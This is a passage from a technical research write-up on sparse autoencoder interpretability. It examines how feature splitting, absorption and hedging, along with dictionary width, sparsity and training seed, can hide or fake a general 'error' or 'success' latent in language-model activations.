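The count depends on the mix of cases. With only 6 failed tool calls in the set instead of 100, a latent that caught 5 of them without false alarms would raise F1 from 0.932 to 0.945. That gain is below the threshold, so the test would not count the latent even though it works well in its own domain. The test set should therefore contain equal numbers of each kind of error, or the researcher should measure recall separately for each kind.

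Small test sets cause the opposite problem. If the held-out set has 60 errors and the classifier catches 54 with two false alarms, catching four more raises F1 by more than 0.03. That threshold came from a spelling task with many tokens, so for errors it makes sense to repeat the test on several random divisions of the data and see how much F1 varies.

### Whether the narrow latents share a direction

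The test would give the same F1 scores if the model had no general concept of error. Suppose the model represents an exception as just $e$, an arithmetic slip as just $a$ and a failed tool call as just $t$. The SAE would again have three latents, which could fire on the same cases as before.

The two cases differ in their decoder directions, where the cosine between any two of the three is 0.8 with the shared direction $g$ and 0 without it. We therefore can't judge generality from the number of narrow latents without also checking whether their decoder directions share a component.

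*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models the pure form of splitting, in which the narrow latents all keep the broad latent's decoder direction and divide up the inputs on which it fired. The cosines between their decoder directions would all be 1. (In absorption, the specific latent's direction changes.) Cosines between real latents will usually be below 1, because the direction of a latent for exceptions, for example, is likely to include features specific to exceptions.

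*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds a second condition for a split, which is that the narrow latents together cover the broad latent's firings and barely overlap with each other. If a smaller dictionary has a broad error latent, it is easy to check what share of its firings the narrow latents cover in each domain. But the broad latent may have merged separate concepts, so the latents' directions still need to be compared even when coverage is good.

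That comparison should use decoder directions, because encoder vectors can be misleading. *Tree SAE* (2026) derives that when one latent in a pair is more specific than the other, its encoder vector is nearly orthogonal to the general latent's decoder direction. A researcher who compared encoder vectors could therefore miss the shared component.

For $m$ decoder directions of length one with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, where $c$ is at least zero, the best single direction captures this share of their total squared length:

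$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\,c}{m}$$

For three latents, this is 87 percent when the cosine is 0.8. When the cosine is 0, it is 33 percent, which any one of the three directions would capture just by matching itself.

A high share still needs a baseline. Three latents might have similar directions because they all fire at the end of a line, or on technical text. The researcher can compute the same figure for latents that fire on working Python code, correct sums and successful tool calls. If those are just as similar, the common component is probably unrelated to errors.

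The common component is also worth testing as a detector. The researcher averages the decoder directions for exceptions and arithmetic slips, then checks whether the average separates failed tool calls from successful ones. This resembles the held-out row of the cross-domain matrix, except that the directions come from latents instead of probes. As with probes, a low cosine similarity between the latents' directions doesn't rule out a weak shared direction.

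Cosines sometimes fail for other reasons. In experiments by Shi and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, decoder cosines did not separate groups of latents for colours, days and temperatures, but statistics on which latents fire together did. These statistics would probably help less with errors from different domains, because a Python exception and an arithmetic slip seldom occur at the same token.

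The survey also covers concepts that take up more than one dimension. GPT-2 small, for example, represents the days of the week on a circle, and an SAE can cover such a shape with many latents, each for a small part of it. If a model represented the severity of an error along a curve, the latents for mild and fatal errors could have quite different directions and still belong to one concept.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

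Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. They developed two methods that can each help investigate a suspected split.

The first is stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If inserting a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked that information, and the researchers call the latent novel. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the two SAEs overlap and the same direction is now added twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE, using a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

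Both kinds appeared when the dictionary for GPT-2 small grew from 768 to 1,536 latents. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one. One of these fired on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours was only about 0.3. Other latents had near duplicates, and some were close to several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined concepts as well as dividing them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a large one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one needs to be active at a time.

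One could apply stitching to errors by adding the latent for failed tool calls from a wide dictionary to a small dictionary that has a single error latent. If the reconstruction of failed tool calls gets worse, the small dictionary already supplied much of that direction, which suggests that the wide dictionary has split one representation. If it improves, the small dictionary was missing something about failed tool calls, which might be a separate concept of tool failure or only the fact that the text involves a tool.

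The cosine shortcut is less informative. A latent along $g + 3t$ has a cosine of 0.32 with a latent along $g$, so it would count as novel under either threshold even though it contains the general direction. Shi and colleagues object that the method imposes a cut-off on cosines that vary continuously.

The second method, the meta-SAE, is better suited to testing generality. It is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on the model's activations, and it breaks each direction into a few "meta-latents". Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. With about four meta-latents active per direction, it explained 55 percent of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The researchers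 also gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. The model chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

If the latents for exceptions, arithmetic slips and failed tool calls all shared one meta-latent, and each also had a meta-latent for its own domain, this would support a common component. The shared meta-latent would still need the same scrutiny as any other candidate, because it might represent a surface property instead of "error", like the capital E in the Einstein example. Finding no shared meta-latent would be weak evidence against a common component, because almost half the variance is unexplained and the meta-SAE, which has its own width and sparsity level, can split the general direction again.

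Shi and colleagues also point out that a meta-SAE works only on decoder weights. It doesn't test whether the parts correspond to anything the model does. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Still, their results make it hard to treat the number of error latents in one dictionary as a fact about the model. Deciding whether those latents represent one feature or many requires examining their directions and how the model uses them.

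### Splits that the model uses

Some splits may be real distinctions, as Bricken and colleagues' conjecture suggests. A coding agent that hits an exception should check the line number in the error message, whereas an agent whose tool call timed out should perhaps try again. A model that handles both well has to distinguish the two errors somewhere, and a wide dictionary with two latents might describe the model better than a small dictionary with one.

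*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) accepts that splitting is desirable when it introduces a new conceptual distinction. Its example of an undesirable split is adding a third latent for cases where two independent properties occur together. Such a latent always lowers L0, but it doesn't always give the shortest total description of the activations, so the paper proposes description length as the criterion. Description length is a better guide than L0, but it measures how compactly a dictionary encodes the activations, and a distinction can shorten the description without affecting what the model does next.

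Other researchers change the training to prevent splits. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty when latents with similar directions fire together, and report less splitting with no loss of reconstruction quality. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises latents that break down into simpler parts, which makes the reconstruction error 9.3 percent larger. These methods may well produce more useful dictionaries. But a single error latent in such an SAE may be a result of the penalty, so it is not independent evidence that the model has a single error concept.

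Switching off the narrow latents one at a time can't show whether the model uses the distinction. The exception latent fires only on exceptions, so switching it off affects only exceptions, whether or not the model treats them differently from other errors.

Substituting one error direction for another is more informative. On a step with a Python exception, the researcher removes the exception latent's contribution and adds the same amount of the failed-tool-call direction. If the agent then repeats the command instead of reading the line number, the model uses the difference between the two directions. If its behaviour stays the same, the difference doesn't matter for that choice, and the split looks more like an artifact. The researcher should also substitute an unrelated direction of the same size. If that doesn't change the behaviour either, the behaviour doesn't depend on the latent,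 and the test gives no evidence about the split.

The narrow latents can mark a real distinction and still share a concept. For example, $g$ could determine whether the model stops to check its work, and $e$ or $t$ could determine what it does about the problem. $g$ would support a claim of generality only if it had the same effect in each domain, whatever the narrow components do.

There is little evidence of this kind so far. In GPT-2 small, *Towards Principled Evaluations* found that a simple two-valued property concerning a name's position in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small, mostly separate set of prompts with no recognisable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study that shows distinct roles for these latents. Until one does, the most likely explanation is that the SAE divided a single property arbitrarily.

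## Finding cases where a specific latent has absorbed the general one

In feature absorption, a general latent appears intact but does not fire on some of the cases it should detect. This is harder to notice than complete splitting, which leaves no general latent at all. For example, a latent might fire on wrong sums, failed tool calls and mistaken bookings but never on Python exceptions, because another latent fires on those instead. Someone who tested it only on Python would wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with errors.

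### Why a general latent goes silent

Let the orthogonal unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions for "error" and "Python exception". The model adds $p$ for every error and also adds $c$ if the error is a Python exception, so $c$ never occurs without $p$.

The obvious dictionary has one latent along $p$ and one along $c$. On a Python exception both fire at strength 1, so the L1 penalty (the total activity) is 2. But the second latent could point along $p + c$ instead. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so this latent can reconstruct the exception by itself with an L1 penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the one using the combined latent has a lower penalty and fewer active latents.

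The general latent must now not fire on Python exceptions, or the SAE would add $p$ twice. An encoder vector of $p - c$ prevents this because its dot product is 1 with an ordinary error, $p$, and 0 with a Python exception, $p + c$.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $p - c$ | $p$ |
| Python exception | $c$ | $p + c$ |

The general latent now detects errors other than Python exceptions. Its decoder direction is still exactly "error", so a researcher who looks only at the decoder will not find that the latent misses Python exceptions.

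If errors occur on 25 percent of tokens and Python exceptions on 5 percent, absorption lowers the average L1 penalty per token from 0.30 to 0.27 and the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. Both reductions are proportional to how often the specific case occurs. The general latent remains only because some errors have no latent of their own. If every kind of error had one, the general latent would never activate, and the feature would be completely split.

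Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move towards absorption gradually. They give the general latent the encoder vector $p - \delta c$ and the specific latent the decoder vector $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$, and the total activity on a Python exception is $2 - \delta$, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof leaves out any penalty for the decoder vector's growing length, but the conclusion still holds with one included. The sparsity penalty is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ increases, from 2 to 1.41.

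### Absorption in a toy model

The proof covers only one family of solutions, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations. They used four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. The first occurred on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. The SAE had four latents, enough for one per feature.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then let the second feature occur only together with the first, keeping its overall rate at 5 percent. The latent for the first feature stopped firing whenever the second was present, and the latent for the second combined the directions of both. The two independent features were unaffected. The SAE had a latent for every feature in both runs, so the result can't be due to too small a dictionary.

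Real concepts vary in strength, and this changes the pattern. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent fired at 1.00 when the feature occurred alone, but at only 0.22 when both features were present at strength 1. It did not fire when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call the weak firing partial absorption. The combined latent can add $p$ and $c$ only in a fixed proportion, so the general latent fires weakly to make up the difference.

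Absorption also occurred when the nesting was imperfect. In one run, where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, down from 1.00. In a similar toy model, a stronger sparsity penalty stopped the general latent from firing at all on those inputs.

An SAE with no L1 penalty, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch, showed the same pattern on twelve features. It can use only a fixed number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them to reconstruct something else.

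Recall may not reveal partial absorption if researchers count any activity above zero as a firing. A general error latent could then have perfect recall in Python while firing there at a fifth of its usual strength, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all those cases. The latent's average strength in each domain is therefore worth reporting along with its recall.

### The latent that missed "short"

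The clearest example in a language model comes from the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues used to count splits. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81 on that task. It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the activations classifies the word correctly.

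Another latent, 1085, fires on variants of the word "short". Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses that contribution. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by "short", and measured how much more strongly it predicted S than the average wrong letter. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced this margin far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed the probe direction from latent 1085, zeroing what remained of it no longer had a significant effect.

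This second experiment is convincing because the change was small. A vector with a cosine of 0.12 to the probe keeps more than 99 percent of its length when the probe direction is removed. Nearly everything specific to the word "short" remained, but the latent no longer affected spelling. So the information that "short" begins with S passed through the small component that latent 1085 had absorbed.

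The case also shows why a latent's strongest examples can mislead. Latent 6510 fires on many words that start with S, and nothing in those examples would suggest that it misses "short". Chanin and colleagues describe such gaps as seemingly arbitrary. Spelling doesn't explain them, because which words the latent misses depends on which words have their own latents.

Such gaps could also weaken interventions. In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's true first letter and turned on the one for another letter. With the best SAEs, the average effect was substantial, but the intervention worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, because turning off latent 6510 has no effect on a word where it was already inactive.

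### Counting absorbed cases by ablation

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with k-sparse probing, so that an ordinary split does not count as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
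3. Estimate how much zeroing each active latent would reduce the model's margin for the correct letter.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the estimated number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and report that any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well. Passing the cosine threshold is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and roughly one random direction in nine would exceed 0.025. The researchers use it mainly as a quick filter. The ablation margin is mostly what identifies the absorbing latent, since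 in a typical case that latent has an effect above 6 and all others are well below 0.5.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, with no obvious pattern by layer.

The rate is probably an underestimate, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a case only when the main latents don't fire at all and one absorbing latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across two or three latents. Karvonen and colleagues later found by inspection that in some SAEs, most cases of absorption involve main latents that fire weakly, several absorbing latents, or both. The original rate could therefore miss most cases in those SAEs.

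The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer. After that, zeroing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the output. Absorption may well continue in the later layers, but this test can't detect it.

The same limit would apply to errors. If an agent reads an exception and the model copies "something failed" to a later token, zeroing the exception latent on the original line could have no effect, even though the latent carries the error direction. A researcher would first need to find where the model moves the information, by replacing activations at different layers and positions and checking which replacements change the output.

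### Counting absorbed cases by projection

Chanin and colleagues suggested replacing ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes to the probe direction. Karvonen and colleagues developed this into the absorption score in SAEBench. For a probe direction $q$ of length one, a latent's contribution on a token is its activity times the dot product of its decoder direction with $q$. If $M$ is the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ that of the absorbing latents, then

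$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

A token gets this score only if the probe classifies it correctly, $M$ is less than the activation vector's projection $x \cdot q$, and $A$ is at least a chosen share of $x \cdot q$. Otherwise its score is 0. The final figure is the average score over all tokens the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so a higher published number means less absorption.

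The score works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but it is sensitive to which latents can count as absorbing. Karvonen and colleagues list a minimum share of 0, a minimum cosine of −1 and no limit on the number of latents, so any active latent with a positive contribution counts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead describes the benchmark's rule as allowing at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, which together must supply at least 40 percent of the projection.

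The table shows the difference this makes for three invented Python exceptions. For each one, the activation vector's projection on an error probe is 10, the exception latent has a cosine above 0.1 with the probe, and many unrelated latents contribute 2 in total through small accidental overlaps.

| | Full absorption | Partial absorption | No absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the general latent | 0 | 3 | 8 |
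| Contribution of the exception latent | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Contribution of unrelated latents | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score if any positive contribution counts | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Score with the stricter rule | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Could count towards the ablation-based rate | Yes | No | No |

With the permissive settings, the score is 0.20 even when no latent has absorbed the error direction. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings, and a score for the error direction needs a baseline from unrelated latents.

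*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) calls the projection method more consistent and reliable across layers. That is a fair description of what the method measures, but it lacks the causal evidence that ablation provides. A high score shows that another latent supplies the probe direction to the reconstruction, but not that the model uses that direction. For a single candidate latent, the projection score can find suspected cases with little compute, and the ablation with the probe direction removed can then test a few of them at an early enough layer.

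A further difficulty is that some papers use the word "absorption" for almost the opposite effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a dictionary that represents apples, bananas and pears by a single direction for fruit and loses the specific latents. They compare the cost of one general latent with the cost of $k$ specific ones when $k$ specific concepts are active at once. If each specific concept adds its own direction with strength $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ is the price of one active latent, the general latent is cheaper when

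$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

When only one concept is active ($k = 1$), no sparsity penalty satisfies this condition, because the general latent does not reduce activity and reconstructs less well. Errors from different domains rarely occur on the same token, so $k$ would nearly always be 1 and this effect should seldom produce a general error latent. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their notion from the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measure. A reader should still check which one a paper means, since the gaps hide some of a general latent's cases, while the effect Zhang and colleagues describe removes the specific latents.

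### Absorption in error and success latents

These measurements concern spelling and other simple categories, so applying them to errors and success is an inference. It is a natural one because these concepts have the same nesting of specific cases within general ones that causes absorption. A Python exception, a wrong sum and a failed tool call are all normally errors. In a coding environment where success means passing the tests, "all tests passed" implies "the task succeeded".

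The nesting is imperfect because a unit test may check that a function raises an exception, in which case the exception means the program works. The toy results suggest that such cases would weaken absorption without preventing it. The severity of errors also varies, which favours partial over full absorption.

Because the saving grows with the frequency of the specific case, a general error latent is most likely to stop firing in the domains that are most common in the SAE's training text. If that text has many Python exceptions and few failed flight bookings, probably only the exceptions will get their own latent. The general latent would then fire on the failed bookings but not on the exceptions. A researcher who started with the domain that has the most data would therefore be testing the general latent where it is most likely to fail.

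This possibility affects how to interpret the evidence on the code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent did not activate on the English phrase "turn rihgt", which Templeton and colleagues took as a sign that it does not simply detect misspellings. That conclusion is sound if the latent has no gaps. However, the latent would also fail to activate if it represented errors in general and a separate latent for English typos had absorbed the error direction in those cases. Nothing in the published tests favours this second explanation, but the lack of activation can't rule it out.

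Absorption shouldn't be assumed whenever a test fails. Someone who attributes a general latent's gap in Python to absorption should be able to name the latent that fires there instead and show that it carries the general direction. For each domain where the candidate doesn't fire, there are three main possibilities. If a dense probe also fails, there is no evidence that the model represents the error linearly at that layer. If the probe succeeds and another latent supplies its direction, absorption is likely. If the probe succeeds but no latent supplies its direction, the information is probably in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

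Choosing the probe is harder for errors than for spelling. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on exceptions, wrong sums and failed tool calls, then finds that the exception latent has a high cosine similarity with it. This could be just because the probe learned to detect exceptions. The researcher should therefore leave the domain under test out of the probe's training data. To test whether the exception latent has absorbed "error", they would train the probe only on wrong sums and failed tool calls.

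The table below compares two models. In the first, from the previous section, each kind of error adds a shared direction $g$ and half of its own direction. The second has no shared direction. Each probe points along the average of the errors it was trained on.

| Training errors for the probe | Cosine with the exception latent if $g$ exists | Cosine if there is no shared direction |
|---|---|---|
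| Exceptions, sums and tool calls | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Sums and tool calls only | 0.84 | 0 |

The exception latent would pass either published cosine threshold with the first probe even if the model had no general concept of error, but it would pass with the second only if the directions overlap. The overlap could still come from a shared cue, such as the word "failed", so the researcher should check that a latent for working Python code doesn't have a similar cosine.

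The experiment on "short" also suggests a causal test. The researcher would remove the held-out probe's direction from the exception latent, then check whether zeroing what remains still changes how the model responds to the exception. The test should measure a behaviour that depends on whether there is an error at all, such as an agent stopping to check its work. Measuring whether the agent names the right exception would reveal little about the general part of the latent, because the specific part would also matter. As a control, removing a different direction of the same size should leave the latent's effect intact.

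### Training methods that reduce absorption

The absorbed solution always has an encoder that differs from its decoder, as the first table shows. One simple remedy is weight tying, which forces each latent to use the same vector for both. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) repeats the claim that this can prevent absorption. Tying does prevent it in toy models, because a latent with the encoder $p - c$ would also have to add $p - c$ to the reconstruction. But tying also made the reconstruction worse when the toy model's features were not quite at right angles. Preventing absorption in a model with ten features is weak evidence that tying would prevent it in a language model.

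The remedy with the best published evidence is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the largest dictionary has 65,536 latents, and the smaller ones consist of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

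Suppose the general error latent is among the first 2,048 and the exception latent is number 50,000. If the general latent stopped firing on exceptions, the four smaller dictionaries would lose the error direction there and their reconstruction errors would rise, because only the full dictionary contains the latent that could replace it. The training loss therefore favors a general latent that keeps firing on exceptions.

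The paper illustrates this on a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on both.

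On Gemma 2 2B, the paper compared it with BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps the most active latents in each batch. Both averaged 40 active latents per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72 percent | 70 percent |

Training took about 50 percent longer with five nested dictionaries. For someone testing a general feature, a tenfold reduction in absorption is well worth losing two points of explained variance. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the designs they tested, particularly with 40 to 200 active latents. With more than 200, the Matryoshka design was often no better than the others across their tests.

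The toy experiment in the Matryoshka paper is less persuasive than the results on Gemma. The training procedure adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity penalty to match the true average number of active features, which was about 1.23 in the toy experiment but is unknown for a language model. According to the paper, the standard SAE did not have this adjustment.

Matryoshka training protects a general latent only if some nested dictionary contains it without the latent that might absorb it. If the general error latent and the exception latent are both among the first 2,048, every nested dictionary contains both, and absorption reduces latent activity in all of them. Latents for frequent kinds of error are the most likely to be among the first 2,048, so the protection may be weakest for common domains such as Python.

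A second risk is that the narrow inner dictionaries can merge concepts that tend to occur together. A Matryoshka SAE might have an early latent for "error" because its first 2,048 latents couldn't represent several kinds of error separately. Finding that latent would be useful, but it would need the same tests as any other candidate. The evidence would be stronger if an ordinary SAE at the same layer had a latent with nearly the same decoder direction that failed to fire where more specific latents fired instead.

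Jin and colleagues instead blame the usual loss for measuring the sparsity of each activation separately, so that nothing in it encourages an SAE to represent the same concept with the same latent on different inputs. They report that their penalty for inconsistency reduces absorption as well as splitting. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text and reports consistently less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Masking can separate words that often appear together, but it isn't clear that this would help as much with errors, because a Python exception usually remains an error whatever the surrounding words are.

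A more basic problem, raised in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is that only the reconstruction term in the usual loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term can favour one of two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, as in the derivation at the start of this section. A better score on first letters shows that a new method has fewer gaps for spelling. Before relying on the method for a success latent, researchers should measure the gaps again on errors or finished tasks, using a probe trained without data from the domain under test.

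## Repeating the analysis with other dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training runs

An SAE can hide a shared concept through splitting or absorption, or make unrelated concepts look like one by merging them. A latent may fire on both syntax errors and wrong answers only because the SAE had too few latents, or could use too few at once, to represent them separately. A general latent found in one dictionary is therefore provisional until the researcher has looked for it in dictionaries with other widths, L0 values and random seeds.

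### How a narrow dictionary merges concepts

Suppose a narrow dictionary has only one latent for two concepts, "syntax error" and "wrong answer", which the model represents by orthogonal unit vectors $s$ and $w$. In text full of failed coding exercises, 5 percent of tokens carry only $s$, 5 percent carry only $w$ and 10 percent carry both. If the latent uses the same unit vector $l$ as its encoder and decoder, it reconstructs an activation $x$ as $(l \cdot x)\,l$, with squared error $\|x\|^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$.

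| Direction of the latent | Error on $s$ alone | Error on $w$ alone | Error on both | Average error per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

Merging the concepts removes two thirds of the error, so training favours it. The merged latent fires at 0.71 on either a syntax error or a wrong answer alone. It would have good recall on both Python files and sums, although the model's two representations have nothing in common.

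*Feature Hedging* shows the same effect in trained SAEs. The researchers trained an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal features, the first of which was present on 25 percent of inputs. When the second feature occurred only with the first, on a fifth of those inputs, the latent acquired a component of the second about a quarter as large as its component of the first. Minimising the squared error as above predicts a ratio of 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this mixing, because the mixed latent fires on no more inputs than a pure one. When the features were correlated but could also occur separately, the latent mixed them under a weak penalty but not under a strong one.

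Features that tend to exclude each other also mixed, but with a negative sign. This matters for success latents because a run rarely both succeeds and fails. In a narrow dictionary, a success latent could contain a negative component of "error" and look like one end of a single scale from error to success, even if the model represents the two separately.

In toy models, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption changes only the encoder of the general latent. The researchers used this difference to measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unextended copy. They measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. Hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it stayed above zero at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536.

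The method also works for a single candidate. In one case, a latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links. If a general error latent lost a component for wrong sums in the same way, it probably had that component because the dictionary was too small.

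### How the wrong L0 has a similar effect

An SAE with enough latents will still mix concepts if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used five orthogonal features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with five latents recovered every feature at an L0 of 2, but at an L0 of 1.8 the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first, even though training started from the correct solution.

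They then used 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again recovered them all. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many remained correct, while with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88), so someone choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

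In this toy model, an SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 during training recovered the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. A published dictionary may therefore have a suitable final L0 but still contain latents damaged by an earlier setting.

To find a suitable L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at a range of values and computing the average absolute cosine between decoder directions:

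$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{F}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos\left(W^{dec}_i, W^{dec}_j\right)\right|$$

If many latents contain some of the same correlated features, their directions overlap and $c_{dec}$ rises. In the toy models, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes also worked best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe most are too sparse. They tested only a few layers of two small models, so this conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence.

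They recommend using $c_{dec}$ to rule out L0 values that are clearly wrong, since its minimum can be broad. It also gives little information about any particular candidate, because only 32,767 of the roughly 537 million pairs of latents in a dictionary of 32,768 involve that candidate. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to become purer while others seemed to become more mixed.

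The right L0 also depends on dictionary width. For an SAE with 25 latents trained on the 50-feature toy model, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were active on average. Even at that L0, the latents mixed in some of the other features because the dictionary was too narrow. Comparing widths at the same L0 can therefore be misleading, and searching for a suitable L0 at each width is better.

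### How often a latent returns when only the seed changes

Training begins from random weights, so two SAEs with identical settings and data can have different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between runs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42 percent of their latents, and about 35 percent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

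Latents with clear descriptions did not always recur in other training runs. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automated label predicted well when it would fire, but its closest counterpart in another run had an alignment of only 0.10.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents reappear across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that had a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. This average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent,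 because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoders to match.

Removing a set of unstable latents damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely unstable latents fire. Labels for unstable latents also described surface patterns more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of labels for stable latents. A success latent that appears in only one run is therefore more likely than usual to be responding to a fragment of text.

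The directions of unstable latents lay in nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run. In a toy model, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a two-dimensional plane, and each SAE divided the plane differently. Individual latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If a success latent has no counterpart in another run, the researcher should check whether a few latents that fire on the same cases can reproduce its direction together. If they can, both runs may have found the same information, but the model may have no single direction corresponding to the original latent.

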